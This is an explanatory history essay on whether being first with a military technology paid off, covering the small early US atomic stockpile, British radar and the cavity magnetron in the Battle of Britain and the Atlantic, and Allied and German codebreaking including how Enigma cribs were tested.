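The United States had very few atomic bombs for most of its monopoly. The official totals below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The Soviet figures are unofficial estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table published by CNDP, an Indian disarmament group.

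| Year | American bombs | Combined American yield (megatons) | Soviet bombs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 120 |

CNDP gives higher American totals, such as 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949. The two sources' totals may be for different times of year, which would make a large difference because the stockpile was growing so fast.

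At short notice, the United States could have done even less than these small numbers suggest. The early bombs came in parts, and a team of 39 people needed two days to put one together. When tension over Berlin began to rise in March 1948, the only such team was in the Pacific preparing for nuclear tests. Planners doubted that they could get 20 bombs ready in 30 days. Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for dropping them, had only six trained atomic crews at the start of that year and enough modified B-29s for one bomb group. Its commander, General George Kenney, thought a successful attack would take at least 200 bombs delivered all at once, which was four times the whole stockpile.

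Very few Americans knew any of this. Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law that governed atomic energy, complained in a 1949 speech that hardly anyone outside a small official circle could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (reprinted in part in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). When General Curtis LeMay, then in charge of Air Force research, asked about the stockpile in 1947, Groves replied that he forced himself to forget the numbers. This secrecy made it harder to plan a war, but it may also have hidden the weakness from Moscow, which was necessary for a bluff like the one with the B-29s.

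By early 1949 the shortage was easing. The current war plan, Trojan, called for 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, including eight on Moscow and seven on Leningrad. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked six officers, two from each service, to work out what the bombing would achieve. In May, Harmon, Rice and their colleagues delivered *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, which historians call the Harmon Report.

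The 1949 Harmon Report estimated that the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many people in the war against Germany and had won. The report concluded that the attack "would not, per se, bring about capitulation". It predicted that most Soviet citizens would become angrier and more willing to fight, and that the Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East until its fuel ran short.

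The Joint Chiefs had told the committee to assume that every bomb would reach its target, which made its estimate optimistic in one respect. A separate study in January 1950 examined delivery under a later plan with 220 bombs. It estimated that 70 to 85 percent of the attacking aircraft would hit their targets, but that up to half the force would be lost. It also reported that little was known about Soviet air defences.

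The Air Force thought the Harmon Report too gloomy. General Hoyt Vandenberg, its chief of staff, argued that so much damage in so short a time would make recovery far harder than the committee allowed, and the Joint Chiefs added a milder version of this point. The report did call an atomic attack the only way to do serious damage quickly to the Soviet war effort, and it recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible. It doubted only that the attack would end the war. Later that year the Joint Chiefs adopted a war plan that also did not count on the bomb to end the war. In the plan, the Western allies lost most of continental Europe and had to fight their way back as they had in 1944.

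### Why didn't the United States attack first?

Some people wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, or at least before it had many. The most famous was John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the implosion bomb and helped found game theory. He thought that war was inevitable once the Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal, and that it would be far more destructive if both sides had one. He concluded that the United States should fight as soon as possible. He is often quoted as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

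In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the West threaten war unless the Soviets accepted international control of atomic energy, hoping they would give way without a fight. In August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews suggested in a speech that the United States start a war to compel peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. A few days later, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

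Von Neumann's conclusion follows if war is certain and an early war would be both winnable and much less destructive than a later one. The first assumption turned out to be wrong, though nobody could have been sure of that in 1948. The second was doubtful even then. The Harmon Report implied that an atomic attack would start a long war in which the Soviets occupied much of Europe, so America's allies would suffer for it. Even after winning, the United States would have had to occupy an enormous country, or go on bombing its reactors for as long as it rebuilt them, to stop the Soviets from trying again.

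Truman's officials rejected preventive war in NSC 68, the strategy paper they wrote in April 1950 in response to the Soviet test. They argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant and that atomic bombs alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender. Truman said in a broadcast that September that preventive wars were for dictators. Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether the United States might have a duty to future generations to choose the moment for war, but his government formally ruled out preventive war the next year.

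The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89) that these rejections hide how seriously officials took the problem. After the Soviet test, they expected the American nuclear advantage to lose its value within a few years, whether or not the United States gained anything from it. Trachtenberg found this worry at high levels of the government, including among people who opposed starting a war, and he thinks it affected how much risk the United States was willing to take. In late 1950, American leaders felt too weak for a general war and were careful not to widen the fighting in Korea. By 1953, they had rearmed and were more willing to escalate.

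The stockpile figures fit this account. The American lead was most useful after the monopoly ended, in the early 1950s, when the United States had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union had dozens at most. Two bombs were enough to matter against Japan, a defeated country with weak air defences, and the United States could use them within weeks of the first test. It needed hundreds against the Soviet Union, along with the aircraft and crews to deliver them, and building that force took longer than the four years the monopoly lasted.

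## Did Britain benefit from radar because it was first?

Radar finds distant objects by sending out pulses of radio waves and timing the echoes. It helped Britain hold off the German air force in 1940 and helped the Allies defeat the German submarines in 1943. Germany entered the war with radar that was in some ways better than Britain's, so a lead in equipment can't explain Britain's success in 1940. By 1943 the Allies had better radar, and the Germans took months to find a countermeasure.

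### Radar before the war

Engineers in several countries had the idea of radar at about the same time, contrary to the popular story, repeated in Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day*, that Britain alone saw what it could do. American researchers demonstrated radar in December 1934, two months before the physicist Robert Watson-Watt wrote the memorandum that started the British programme. A French company began sea trials of an obstacle detector on the liner *Normandie* in mid-1935, according to Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen's *The Cavity Magnetron* (2013). By 1936 the German navy was developing several sets, according to the website NavWeaps.

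Chain Home, the line of radar stations along the British coast, went into service in 1938. It used wavelengths of several metres, which required fixed masts more than 100 metres tall, so each station could watch only one stretch of sea. Its bearings on aircraft could be wrong by up to 12 degrees. The German Freya radar used a wavelength of about 2.4 metres, and its aerial was small enough to rotate fully. In December 1939 a Freya detected British bombers approaching Wilhelmshaven, and German fighters shot down about half of them.

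Chain Home had a longer range than Freya, about 160 kilometres against 120, and it could estimate an aircraft's height, which Freya could not. But its designers had chosen long wavelengths because they could build such a system quickly, and later radars used much shorter ones. Clark's *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II*, a study for a US Air Force staff college, calls Chain Home a technical dead end that the British combined with an innovative command system.

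### From the radar screen to the fighter pilot

That system takes its name from Hugh Dowding, the head of the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command. A typical raid in August 1940 began with German bombers gathering over northern France. Chain Home stations in Kent and Sussex could detect them before they set out across the Channel. An operator at each station read the distance from the position of the echo on a screen, worked out a bearing and a height, and guessed the number of aircraft from the shape of the echo.

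The operators telephoned their readings to a filter room at Dowding's headquarters near London. Several stations would report the same raid in different places because their bearings were poor. At a distance of 100 kilometres, an error of 12 degrees moves an aircraft about 20 kilometres sideways. The distances were much more accurate, usually to within about a kilometre, so the filter room staff drew an arc around each station at the distance it had reported and looked for the point where the arcs crossed. They also removed duplicate reports and tracks of friendly aircraft.

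The filter room then passed a single track to the operations rooms that controlled the fighters. There, plotters, most of them from the Women's Auxiliary Air Force, moved counters across a large map table. The colour of each counter matched a coloured segment on the clock, so a controller could see at a glance which positions were out of date. The controller at Uxbridge decided which squadrons in the south-east should take off. Officers at the local sector stations then guided the pilots by radio, giving them a course and a height.

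To do this, the sector controller had to know where his own fighters were. Chain Home faced out to sea and could not track them, so selected fighters automatically transmitted a tone at regular intervals, and three ground stations took bearings on it. Once the bombers crossed the coast, volunteers of the Observer Corps followed them by eye and ear and telephoned in their positions.

A squadron needed roughly a quarter of an hour to take off and climb to the bombers' height, but bombers could cross the Channel at Dover in less than half that time. Without early warning, Dowding would have had to keep fighters in the air all day, which would have worn out his pilots and left many of them refuelling when a raid came. On 15 August the Germans sent bombers from Norway and Denmark against northern England, expecting to find few fighters there. British squadrons met them over the sea, and the Germans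 never tried another large daylight raid from that direction.

Much of this organisation was older than radar. The British had built a network of observers, telephones and control rooms to defend London in the First World War, and an officer had proposed the map table in 1918. In the late 1930s the air force practised interceptions and found that information was reaching pilots too late, so Dowding's staff redesigned how it was passed on. Germany expected to be the attacker, so it had less reason to do this work. Its intelligence officers also thought that ground control would tie British fighters to their home areas, but it allowed controllers to concentrate them. The Germans bombed several radar stations on 12 August but soon gave up attacking them systematically.

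Britain's success with radar in 1940 therefore resembles the adoption of electric motors, which required factories to be rebuilt. Both devices were of limited use until people changed how they worked, although an air force could make the changes in five years rather than fifty. Germany's lack of a comparable system made little difference to the result, because early warning was chiefly useful to the defender. Britain was the first to field a complete air-defence system and benefited from it, but would probably have benefited just as much if Germany had built one too.

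A controller could bring a pilot to within a few kilometres of the bombers, close enough to see them in daylight but not at night. After the Germans switched to night bombing in the autumn of 1940, radar-guided defence was ineffective until early 1941. Night fighters needed their own radar, small enough to carry and precise enough to locate a single aircraft.

### Why ten centimetres mattered

An aerial must be several wavelengths across to focus radio waves into a narrow beam. The first successful British airborne radar sets used a wavelength of about 1.5 metres, so a beam 10 degrees wide would have needed an aerial about 10 metres across. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, the same beam needed a dish only 70 centimetres across, which could fit under the nose of a bomber.

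A narrow radar beam can pick out a surfaced submarine at a greater distance because it illuminates less sea at once. The sea reflects radar too, and a wide beam returns echoes from so much water that they can hide the submarine's echo. Echoes from the ground caused a similar problem for night fighters, whose metre-wave sets could not detect targets farther away than the fighter's own height.

Engineers could already generate 10-centimetre waves, but with far less than the roughly one kilowatt that Blanchard and colleagues give as the minimum for a useful radar. The cavity magnetron supplied that power. It is a copper block with a central hole and a ring of smaller cavities opening into it. A magnet makes electrons circle in the central hole, and as they pass the openings they set up oscillations in the cavities, much as air blown across the top of a bottle produces a note. On 21 February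 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, at the University of Birmingham, produced 400 watts at just under 10 centimetres, roughly a hundred times the power previously available at that wavelength.

Randall and Boot did not know that others had already built similar devices. Alekseev and Malairov had obtained 300 watts at 9 centimetres from a four-cavity magnetron in Leningrad in 1936 and 1937, but they could not increase the power without burning out the cathode, the part that emits the electrons. In Japan, Shigeru Nakajima had obtained 500 watts at 10 centimetres in April 1939. When he saw an early British magnetron in a London museum in 1953, he could not at first tell it from his own. The German electronics company Telefunken had also filed patents on the idea.

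Britain's lead began when Eric Megaw, at the General Electric Company's laboratory in Wembley, turned the Birmingham device into a compact sealed tube that a factory could make. The original was a laboratory apparatus sealed with wax and permanently attached to a vacuum pump. In May 1940 Maurice Ponte brought Megaw samples of a French magnetron with an oxide-coated cathode, though Ponte was not told about the British cavities. When Megaw put that kind of cathode into his own design, the tube's peak power rose to 15 kilowatts and it lasted much longer.

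The Japanese navy put a 10-centimetre radar on some warships in 1942, but it was much less powerful than Allied sets. The first country to invent the technology was not the first to field it, and the Allies gained because they produced powerful sets in large numbers.

### Giving the lead away

Britain could not have made enough of these sets alone. In August 1940, after France's defeat, Churchill approved a plan by his government's scientific adviser, Henry Tizard, to give British technical secrets to the still neutral United States. The Tizard mission brought a magnetron, which American engineers first saw working at Bell Laboratories on 6 October. *The development of E1189 magnetron* recounts that they X-rayed it the next day and found eight cavities, although the British drawings showed only six.

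The Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up its Radiation Laboratory that autumn to build radars around the device. In *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (1985), Brittain credits the laboratory with more than 100 radar systems. Blanchard and colleagues count more than 150 new American designs between 1941 and 1944. Brittain puts American wartime spending on radar at over $2 billion, slightly more than the Manhattan Project had cost by the end of August 1945. According to Imperial War Museums, Britain, the United States and Canada made well over a million magnetrons during the war.

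Under Tizard's bargain, Britain gave up its monopoly to get a larger lead for the alliance. This worked because the United States had the industry to exploit the secret and an interest in Britain's survival. Blanchard and colleagues estimate that the Allies were soon two or three years ahead of Germany in radar.

### The contest at sea

German submarines, or U-boats, spent most of their time on the surface because they needed air to run their diesel engines and recharge their batteries. Boats based in France crossed the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic, usually surfacing at night. From early 1941 Allied patrol aircraft searched for them with metre-wave radar, but at night the aircrews could seldom see a U-boat well enough to attack it. In June 1942 the British began fitting aircraft with the Leigh Light, a powerful searchlight that the crew switched on during the final approach.

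The Germans responded quickly with a receiver called Metox, which picked up the radar's transmissions and warned the crew to dive. The U-boat could usually detect the aircraft first because its receiver picked up the radar pulse directly, while the radar had to detect a faint echo from the U-boat. On 27 July, less than two months after the Leigh Light went into use, the German navy had 60 warning receivers ready to install, according to Ghost Bombers, a website on wartime air operations.

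Metox could not detect 10-centimetre radar. The British had used H2S, a bomber navigation radar with a magnetron, over Germany for only a few days when a Stirling bomber carrying a set crashed near Rotterdam on the night of 2 February 1943. A committee of German experts first met to study the captured radar on 22 February. At about the same time, the navy's head of ordnance reported that German receivers could not detect wavelengths below 20 centimetres. Karl Dönitz, the commander of the navy, suspected that radar in that range had caused two recent U-boat losses in the Bay of Biscay.

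The Germans therefore understood the danger before most of the new radars had reached British patrol aircraft, but they still lacked a countermeasure. Following the committee's minutes, Bauer, in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (2009), blames this on bombing, a shortage of engineers and an overloaded industry rather than ignorance. The new warning receiver, Naxos, needed crystal detectors, which German firms could not yet make reliably. On 19 May the navy had five Naxos sets in operation, and Bauer thinks even these were probably on trial.

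Copying the radar was harder still. In June, Telefunken and another firm together made about six copies of the British magnetron a week. Around September, bombing destroyed the workshop that made most of them, and the committee planned to restart production at no more than five a month.

The Germans lost about 41 U-boats in May 1943, and on 24 May Dönitz withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic convoy routes. The U-boats did not get Naxos until that autumn, and they needed an improved version to detect the British airborne sets reliably. A captured British airman had persuaded the Germans that aircraft were homing on radiation from Metox, so in August the navy ordered crews to stop using it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume 3*, an American study based on decrypted signals, found that U-boat commanders also neglected their own radar until the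 spring of 1944 because they feared that Allied aircraft would detect it.

Ten-centimetre radar gave Allied patrol aircraft a lead of roughly six months before a partial countermeasure appeared. Germany took much longer to field equipment of the same kind. A German night-fighter radar based on the captured magnetron entered service only in the last weeks of the war, and only about 25 were used.

### How much of the victory was due to radar?

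Radar was one of several things that improved in the same months. Escort carriers and long-range Liberator bombers closed the gap in mid-Atlantic that aircraft had been unable to reach, so airborne radar could be used against U-boats there. The Naval Submarine League, an American association, also lists new destroyer escorts, forward-firing Hedgehog bombs, torpedoes that followed a submarine's sound, and deeper settings for depth charges. The Allies used decrypted U-boat signals to decide where to send some of these forces.

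The best evidence for radar's own contribution comes from attacks in darkness or fog. In early May 1943 more than 40 U-boats gathered against the slow convoy ONS 5 and sank about a dozen ships. Fog then came down, and on the night of 5 May the escorts used 10-centimetre radar to find U-boats that could not see them, and sank several. Without radar, the same escorts would have had much less chance of finding the attackers on the surface.

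Robert Fisher, a naval historian, notes that Canadian escorts sank five U-boats in two months in the summer of 1942 and then none for almost four months. Many of the escorts still had metre-wave radar when U-boats began using Metox receivers, which could detect it. This fits the idea that detectable radar lost much of its value, although five sinkings are too few to rule out luck.

U-boats returned to the convoy routes in September 1943 and again suffered heavy losses for little gain. They continued to do badly after they received the Naxos radar detector. By then the Allies had so many escorts and aircraft that they no longer needed their radar to go undetected. The head start probably hastened the victory and saved many ships, but production and training made the victory last.

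### Window and the cost of teaching an enemy

Secrecy also delayed the magnetron's use. British officials hesitated to fly it over Germany because its solid copper block would probably survive a crash. Bernard Lovell, who led the work on H2S, calculated that this caution delayed the equipment by six months, as he explains in *My paper on the story of the magnetron*. He learned decades later that Telefunken had already known the principle from Soviet work.

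Officials hesitated even longer over Window, strips of metal foil that bombers could drop to confuse radar. A strip half a wavelength long reflects radio waves strongly, and a falling cloud of them fills the screen with false echoes. The main German gun-laying and fighter-control radar, Würzburg, worked at about 54 centimetres, so strips about 27 centimetres long would blind it. Both sides had established by 1942 that the method worked, but held it back because an enemy who picked up a strip could copy it without the skilled industry needed to reproduce the magnetron.

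By the summer of 1943 the British had less to fear from Germany copying Window, strips of foil that confused radar, because most German bombers were deployed elsewhere and newer British radars were harder to confuse. On the night of 24 July, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped Window for the first time. Only 12 of about 790 failed to return, roughly a quarter of the usual loss rate for that city. The Allied raids on Hamburg over the next ten days killed up to 41,000 people.

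The Germans began to adapt within weeks. They sent single-seat day fighters to hunt by the light of searchlights and fires, modified their ground radars, and gave night fighters a new radar with a wavelength of more than 3 metres, which the existing strips hardly affected. They also fitted some night fighters with a version of Naxos that homed in on the bombers' H2S. In March 1944 the British lost 95 of the 795 bombers they sent to Nuremberg. German bombers had by then dropped foil over England, as British officials had feared, but Germany had too few bombers there to gain much from it.

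## What did codebreaking achieve in the Second World War, and why did it depend on secrecy?

British and American codebreakers read a large share of Germany's and Japan's secret radio messages in the Second World War. The Allies used these messages to steer convoys away from U-boats, find enemy supply ships and learn of a Japanese attack in time to set an ambush. This lead was unusually fragile because Germany could have ended much of it by changing its ciphers if it had known that the Allies were reading them.

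### How the codebreakers read Enigma

The German armed forces enciphered most of their radio messages on Enigma, a portable machine with a keyboard and 26 lamps. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard that swapped some letters in pairs, then through three rotors with scrambled wiring, and back by a different path to light a lamp. At least one rotor turned at every keystroke, so the same key usually lit a different lamp the next time. The receiver needed a machine with the same rotors, starting positions and plugboard connections, and the Germans changed most of these settings daily. With ten cables, there were about 150 trillion ways to wire the plugboard alone.

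In late 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the military Enigma without seeing one. He used the mathematics of permutations and lists of settings that a German informer had sold to French intelligence. In July 1939, a few weeks before Germany invaded, the Poles gave the British and French everything they knew. Their methods relied on the German habit of enciphering each message's starting position twice, which ended in May 1940. By then Alan Turing had designed a British machine, the bombe, that needed only a correct guess at a few words of the message.

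Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, called a guess at a message's wording a crib. Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, gives the example of a weather station that opened its messages with the German for "from weather station Boulogne". The German navy also sent some warnings about mines both in Enigma and in a simpler dockyard cipher, according to the website Cipher Machines and Cryptology. Once Bletchley could read the dockyard version, it had a crib for the Enigma version. The Royal Air Force sometimes laid mines just to provoke these warnings.

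Suppose that Bletchley picks up the letters QJKTRXBEM and suspects that they hide the word WETTER, German for "weather". Enigma could never encipher a letter as itself, so the codebreaker slides the guess along and rejects any position where a letter meets itself:

| Letter number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted message | Q | J | K | T | R | X | B | E | M | |
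| Guess starts at 1 | W | E | T | T | E | R | | | | T meets T |
| Guess starts at 2 | | W | E | T | T | E | R | | | T meets T |
| Guess starts at 3 | | | W | E | T | T | E | R | | Possible |
| Guess starts at 4 | | | | W | E | T | T | E | R | E meets E |

If the guess is right, E became T at letter 4, T became R at letter 5, and R became E at letter 8. These three steps form a loop from E back to E.

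The bombe used loops like this to test rotor positions. For any trial position, the codebreakers knew how the rotors would scramble each letter but not how the operator had wired the plugboard. Suppose the plugboard swaps E with A. At letter 4 the rotors turn A into, say, G, so the plugboard must swap G with T. At letter 5 they turn G into M, so it must swap M with R. At letter 8 they must turn M back into A. If they produce Y instead, the plugboard would have to swap E with both A and Y, which is impossible. If all 26 possibilities for E fail, the rotor position is wrong.

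In any given order, three rotors have 17,576 starting positions. The bombe ran through these electrically and stopped at any it could not rule out. With only one short loop, most wrong positions would pass by chance, so a useful crib had to be longer and contain several loops.

### Why the Germans must not find out

The Allies had to hide both their codebreaking and any sign of its results, because a broken cipher is easier to fix, once its owner knows about it, than a new radar is to counter. The Germans needed months to counter ten-centimetre radar even after capturing a set. Hidden software flaws are like broken ciphers in this respect, since the owner can usually repair them once they are discovered.

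Outside Bletchley, only a few dozen people in the leadership of the British and American navies saw this intelligence, which the British called Ultra. Admiralty rules forbade any operation that might make the enemy suspect the source. In the Mediterranean, the British would not attack a supply ship unless a second source, such as a reconnaissance aircraft, could explain how they had found it. They also spread a rumour that a new radar could detect U-boats at very long range.

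Oehlen, an economist at Stockholm University, tested how far the Allies held back. He matched 43,272 decrypted U-boat messages, from December 1942 to the end of the war, with the records of individual U-boats. For at least five days after the Allies decrypted a message giving a U-boat's position, that U-boat sank about 80 percent fewer merchant ships than he would otherwise have expected. Decrypting messages that gave no position had almost no effect, which suggests that the gain came from reading the message and not just from taking a bearing on the transmitter. Yet the Allies sank only about one extra U-boat for every 90 positions they read.

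Oehlen attributes part of this difference to deliberate restraint. The German command knew about every U-boat it lost, but could not tell whether a convoy that failed to appear had been warned or had just taken another route. The Allies could therefore reroute ships freely but had to be careful about attacks. He finds that decrypts led to more U-boat losses in 1944 and 1945, when the secret had less time left to be useful, and in American waters, where commanders used it more boldly. He admits that restraint can't be the whole explanation. Many decrypts came too late, and a submarine is hard to find even when the hunters know roughly where it is. U-860 reported its exact position in the South Atlantic on 9 June 1944 and the Allies read the message the next day, but their aircraft didn't find it until 15 June.

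Dönitz suspected more than once that the Allies were reading his messages, but internal inquiries found Enigma secure each time. In the 1943 inquiry, according to the history blog Weapons and Warfare, the head of German naval intelligence pointed to Allied reports on U-boat positions that the Germans had decrypted. In those reports, the Allies attributed their information to direction-finding, the use of radio bearings to locate a transmitter, keeping up their cover story even in their own secret messages.

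### The blackout of 1942

The British began to read U-boat messages regularly in mid-1941, after capturing codebooks. At 10.40 a.m. on 12 October, Bletchley told the Admiralty that four U-boats threatened convoy SC 48. The Admiralty passed the warning to Washington half an hour later, and by 1.15 p.m. the convoy had orders to change course. Three days later another U-boat found the convoy by chance, and the convoy lost three ships. Bletchley decrypted the instructions to that U-boat and its neighbours 26 hours too late.

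On 1 February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a new Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley could not read their messages again until December. This blackout is close to a natural experiment, because the intelligence stopped suddenly and then started again. Oehlen reports that U-boats sank merchant ships two to three times as fast during the blackout. Atlantic convoy losses were three times as high in the second half of 1942 as a year earlier, and the Naval History and Heritage Command blames the blackout for part of the rise.

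But other things changed at almost the same time. The United States had entered the war in December 1941, and U-boats moved to its coast to attack ships that were sailing alone with hardly any air cover. There were no convoys there yet, so the Allies could not have used decrypts to reroute them. The average number of U-boats at sea in the Atlantic also rose from 22 in January 1942 to 93 in September, according to *Heavy Sinkings on East Coast of United States*, a chapter of a history of anti-submarine warfare. Four times as many U-boats could have sunk three times as many ships even without the codebreaking blackout. German codebreakers were also having more success against British naval ciphers, as the Naval Historical Society of Australia points out.

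A better measure is therefore how easily each U-boat could find a convoy. The US Navy Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* (1952) used both sides' records to estimate this. It counted the convoys that U-boats found on the routes between North America and Britain, then adjusted for the number of U-boats and convoys at sea to get roughly the area that one U-boat could search in a day. For convoys on which German codebreakers had no useful information, this area fell from 2,450 square miles in the second half of 1942 to 1,400 between January and May 1943, when the Allies were reading Enigma again.

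That is a fall of about 40 percent. American entry into the war can't explain the fall, because both periods came after it. Winter storms and more air patrols may explain some of the fall, but it is still better evidence than the total number of ships sunk.

The Allies also changed their convoy routes, which had stayed much the same for most of the blackout. In January 1943 they moved some convoys off the old routes, and in the first two weeks of the month the U-boats found only one. In his war diary, Dönitz called it "quite inexplicable" that the English had kept to the old routes for six months.

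The improvement did not last. The military historian Keegan (2007) notes in *The Battle of the Atlantic* that the great convoy battles of early 1943 took place even though the British were often reading Enigma as fast as the Germans were. In March, U-boats sank 48 ships in the North Atlantic, up from 36 in February. There were now so many U-boats that convoys could not avoid them all. Decryption was also slow that month. The Operations Evaluation Group's tables show that the Allies read only about 12 percent of messages within a day in March, compared with 44 percent in April.

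Oehlen estimates that Enigma decrypts saved 421 merchant ships between December 1942 and the end of the war, a period in which the Allies lost 601. He attributes about 322 of the saved ships to the Allies knowing where a U-boat was, and the other 99 to decrypts having helped to sink U-boats earlier. To get the figure of 322, he multiplies the average effect of a revealed position by six days and by 7,443 revelations. This may count some days twice, because a U-boat often reported its position again within six days. He also compares German submarines with Italian and Japanese ones, whose situation had not changed, in the four months before and after December 1942. This gives a fall in sinkings of about 32 percent, but the comparison is not very close because the submarines fought in such different waters.

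### German codebreakers read the convoy ciphers

Germany read Allied messages too. Its naval codebreakers could often supply a convoy's route, its meeting point with its escorts and any change of course ordered after it had sailed. The Operations Evaluation Group studied 266 convoys between July 1942 and March 1944 and found that the Germans had timely information on 98. U-boats found 49 percent of those and 26 percent of the rest. Behrens (1954), in *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication*, estimated that this intelligence doubled the rate at which U-boats found convoys and probably led to the loss of more than 60 additional Allied ships.

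For much of the Battle of the Atlantic, each side could read some of the other's coded messages, and in early 1943 their codebreaking partly cancelled out. The Allies could find out where a group of U-boats was waiting and order a convoy around it, but the Germans might read that order and move the U-boats. This happened to convoy HX 229 in March 1943. HX 229 and a nearby convoy, SC 122, lost 22 ships between them.

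Dönitz reacted to the diversion of HX 229 by cancelling orders only a few hours old. American codebreakers read his new orders and concluded from the quick change that he must be reading the convoy cipher. The Allies changed the cipher in June 1943, after which the Germans could read almost nothing useful. Codebreaking had thus helped the Allies protect their own messages, and because they could still read German ones, their lead over Germany became much larger.

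Germany had a similar success in North Africa. From January to June 1942 it read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, which gave General Erwin Rommel good information about the British army he was fighting.

### Did Ultra shorten the war?

The best-known estimate of codebreaking's effect on the war is from Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the writing of the official history of British wartime intelligence. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* reports his view that without Ultra the war would certainly have lasted a year longer, and might have lasted two. Popular accounts often say he estimated two to four years.

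In his lecture *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) argued that without Ultra, Rommel would have taken Egypt in the summer of 1942 and delayed the Allied conquest of North Africa by at least a year. Allied shipbuilding would eventually have outpaced the U-boats, but not in time for an invasion of France in 1944. The invasion also depended on knowing where the German divisions were, and the Allies made only two mistakes that mattered in locating the 58 in the west. Hinsley concluded that without Ultra the landings might have been delayed until 1946, when Germany would have had stronger coastal defences, better U-boats and more jet aircraft.

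The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a later landing in France would not necessarily have delayed Germany's defeat. The Soviet army was already driving the Germans back, and the United States had an atomic bomb by August 1945. Hinsley mentioned both and said that nobody could know what would have happened. His estimate is therefore better evidence about the date of the invasion than about the length of the war.

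Hinsley's account of 1941 is also open to dispute. He reports that U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941 and 120,000 tons a month in the rest of the year, and he credits Ultra with the fall. Oehlen sees little change in the number of ships sunk around the time of the first break, and suggests that the Allies were still learning to use the intelligence. Germany had also sent 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean. Hinsley attributes this to Ultra too, because the British had used decrypts to sink so many of Rommel's supply ships that Germany had to respond.

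Clay Blair, a historian of the U-boat war, was more sceptical about how much decrypts helped attacks on U-boats. Chris Intel Corner (2012), a blog on wartime codebreaking, quotes him as saying that they helped to sink only two of nine U-boat tankers, which refuelled other U-boats at sea. Blair was relying on the Operations Evaluation Group's report, but according to that report, decrypts could have led American aircraft carriers directly to U-boats in five of their nine main hunts in the summer of 1943. In the other four, the Americans had learned from earlier decrypts how the Germans arranged refuelling and which radio operators belonged to the tankers.

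Good intelligence could not replace ships and soldiers. In May 1941 the British had full details of the German plan to attack Crete but still lost the island. Hinsley also points out that during the Norwegian campaign of 1940 Bletchley produced many decrypts that commanders could not use, because nobody had worked out how to deliver them securely. As with radar, the British had to build an organisation around codebreaking before it was much use.

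The clearest case of codebreaking deciding a battle comes from the Pacific. In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers in Hawaii partly read a Japanese naval code and learned of a coming attack on a place called "AF". They suspected it was Midway, so the base there sent an uncoded message saying it was short of fresh water. The Japanese soon reported that AF was short of water, confirming their guess. Admiral Chester Nimitz positioned three aircraft carriers to surprise the attackers, and in June the Americans sank four Japanese carriers for the loss of one. They still needed skill and a good deal of luck, but without the warning their carriers would probably have been somewhere else. A few days later the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the navy had known the Japanese plan in advance, but Japan seems not to have noticed.

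### Two inventions that stayed secret

Secrecy made codebreaking useful in war, but it also kept codebreaking technology from spreading. Berlin exchanged its most important messages with senior generals by enciphered teleprinter instead of Enigma. To help break this traffic, the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers built Colossus, an electronic machine that rapidly compared streams of enciphered letters to find the most likely settings. The first began work at Bletchley in early 1944, and there were ten by the end of the war. Hinsley says that in March 1944 Bletchley broke into the link between Berlin and the German commander in western Europe, which helped the Allies locate his divisions before the invasion.

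Colossus was one of the first large electronic digital computers, but engineers elsewhere could not learn from it. After the war the British dismantled most of the machines and told their designer, Tommy Flowers, to destroy his records. The public knew almost nothing about them until the 1970s. The Americans announced their own electronic computer, ENIAC, in 1946, and it became the better-known model. Colossus still had some influence through the mathematician Max Newman, who had run the section that used it. He went on to found the laboratory in Manchester where the first electronic stored-program computer ran in 1948. Colossus could not store a program and did only one kind of work, so publishing its design might not have given Britain a lasting lead. But because it was secret, few people could try to improve it or find other uses for it.

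Public-key cryptography is a clearer case of a country gaining little from inventing something first. Older ciphers require the sender and receiver to share a secret key. Someone has to deliver that key safely, and a spy can steal it, as the Walker ring did with American naval keys. In a public-key system, the receiver publishes one key for locking messages and keeps a different one secret for unlocking them, so two strangers can exchange secret messages without meeting.

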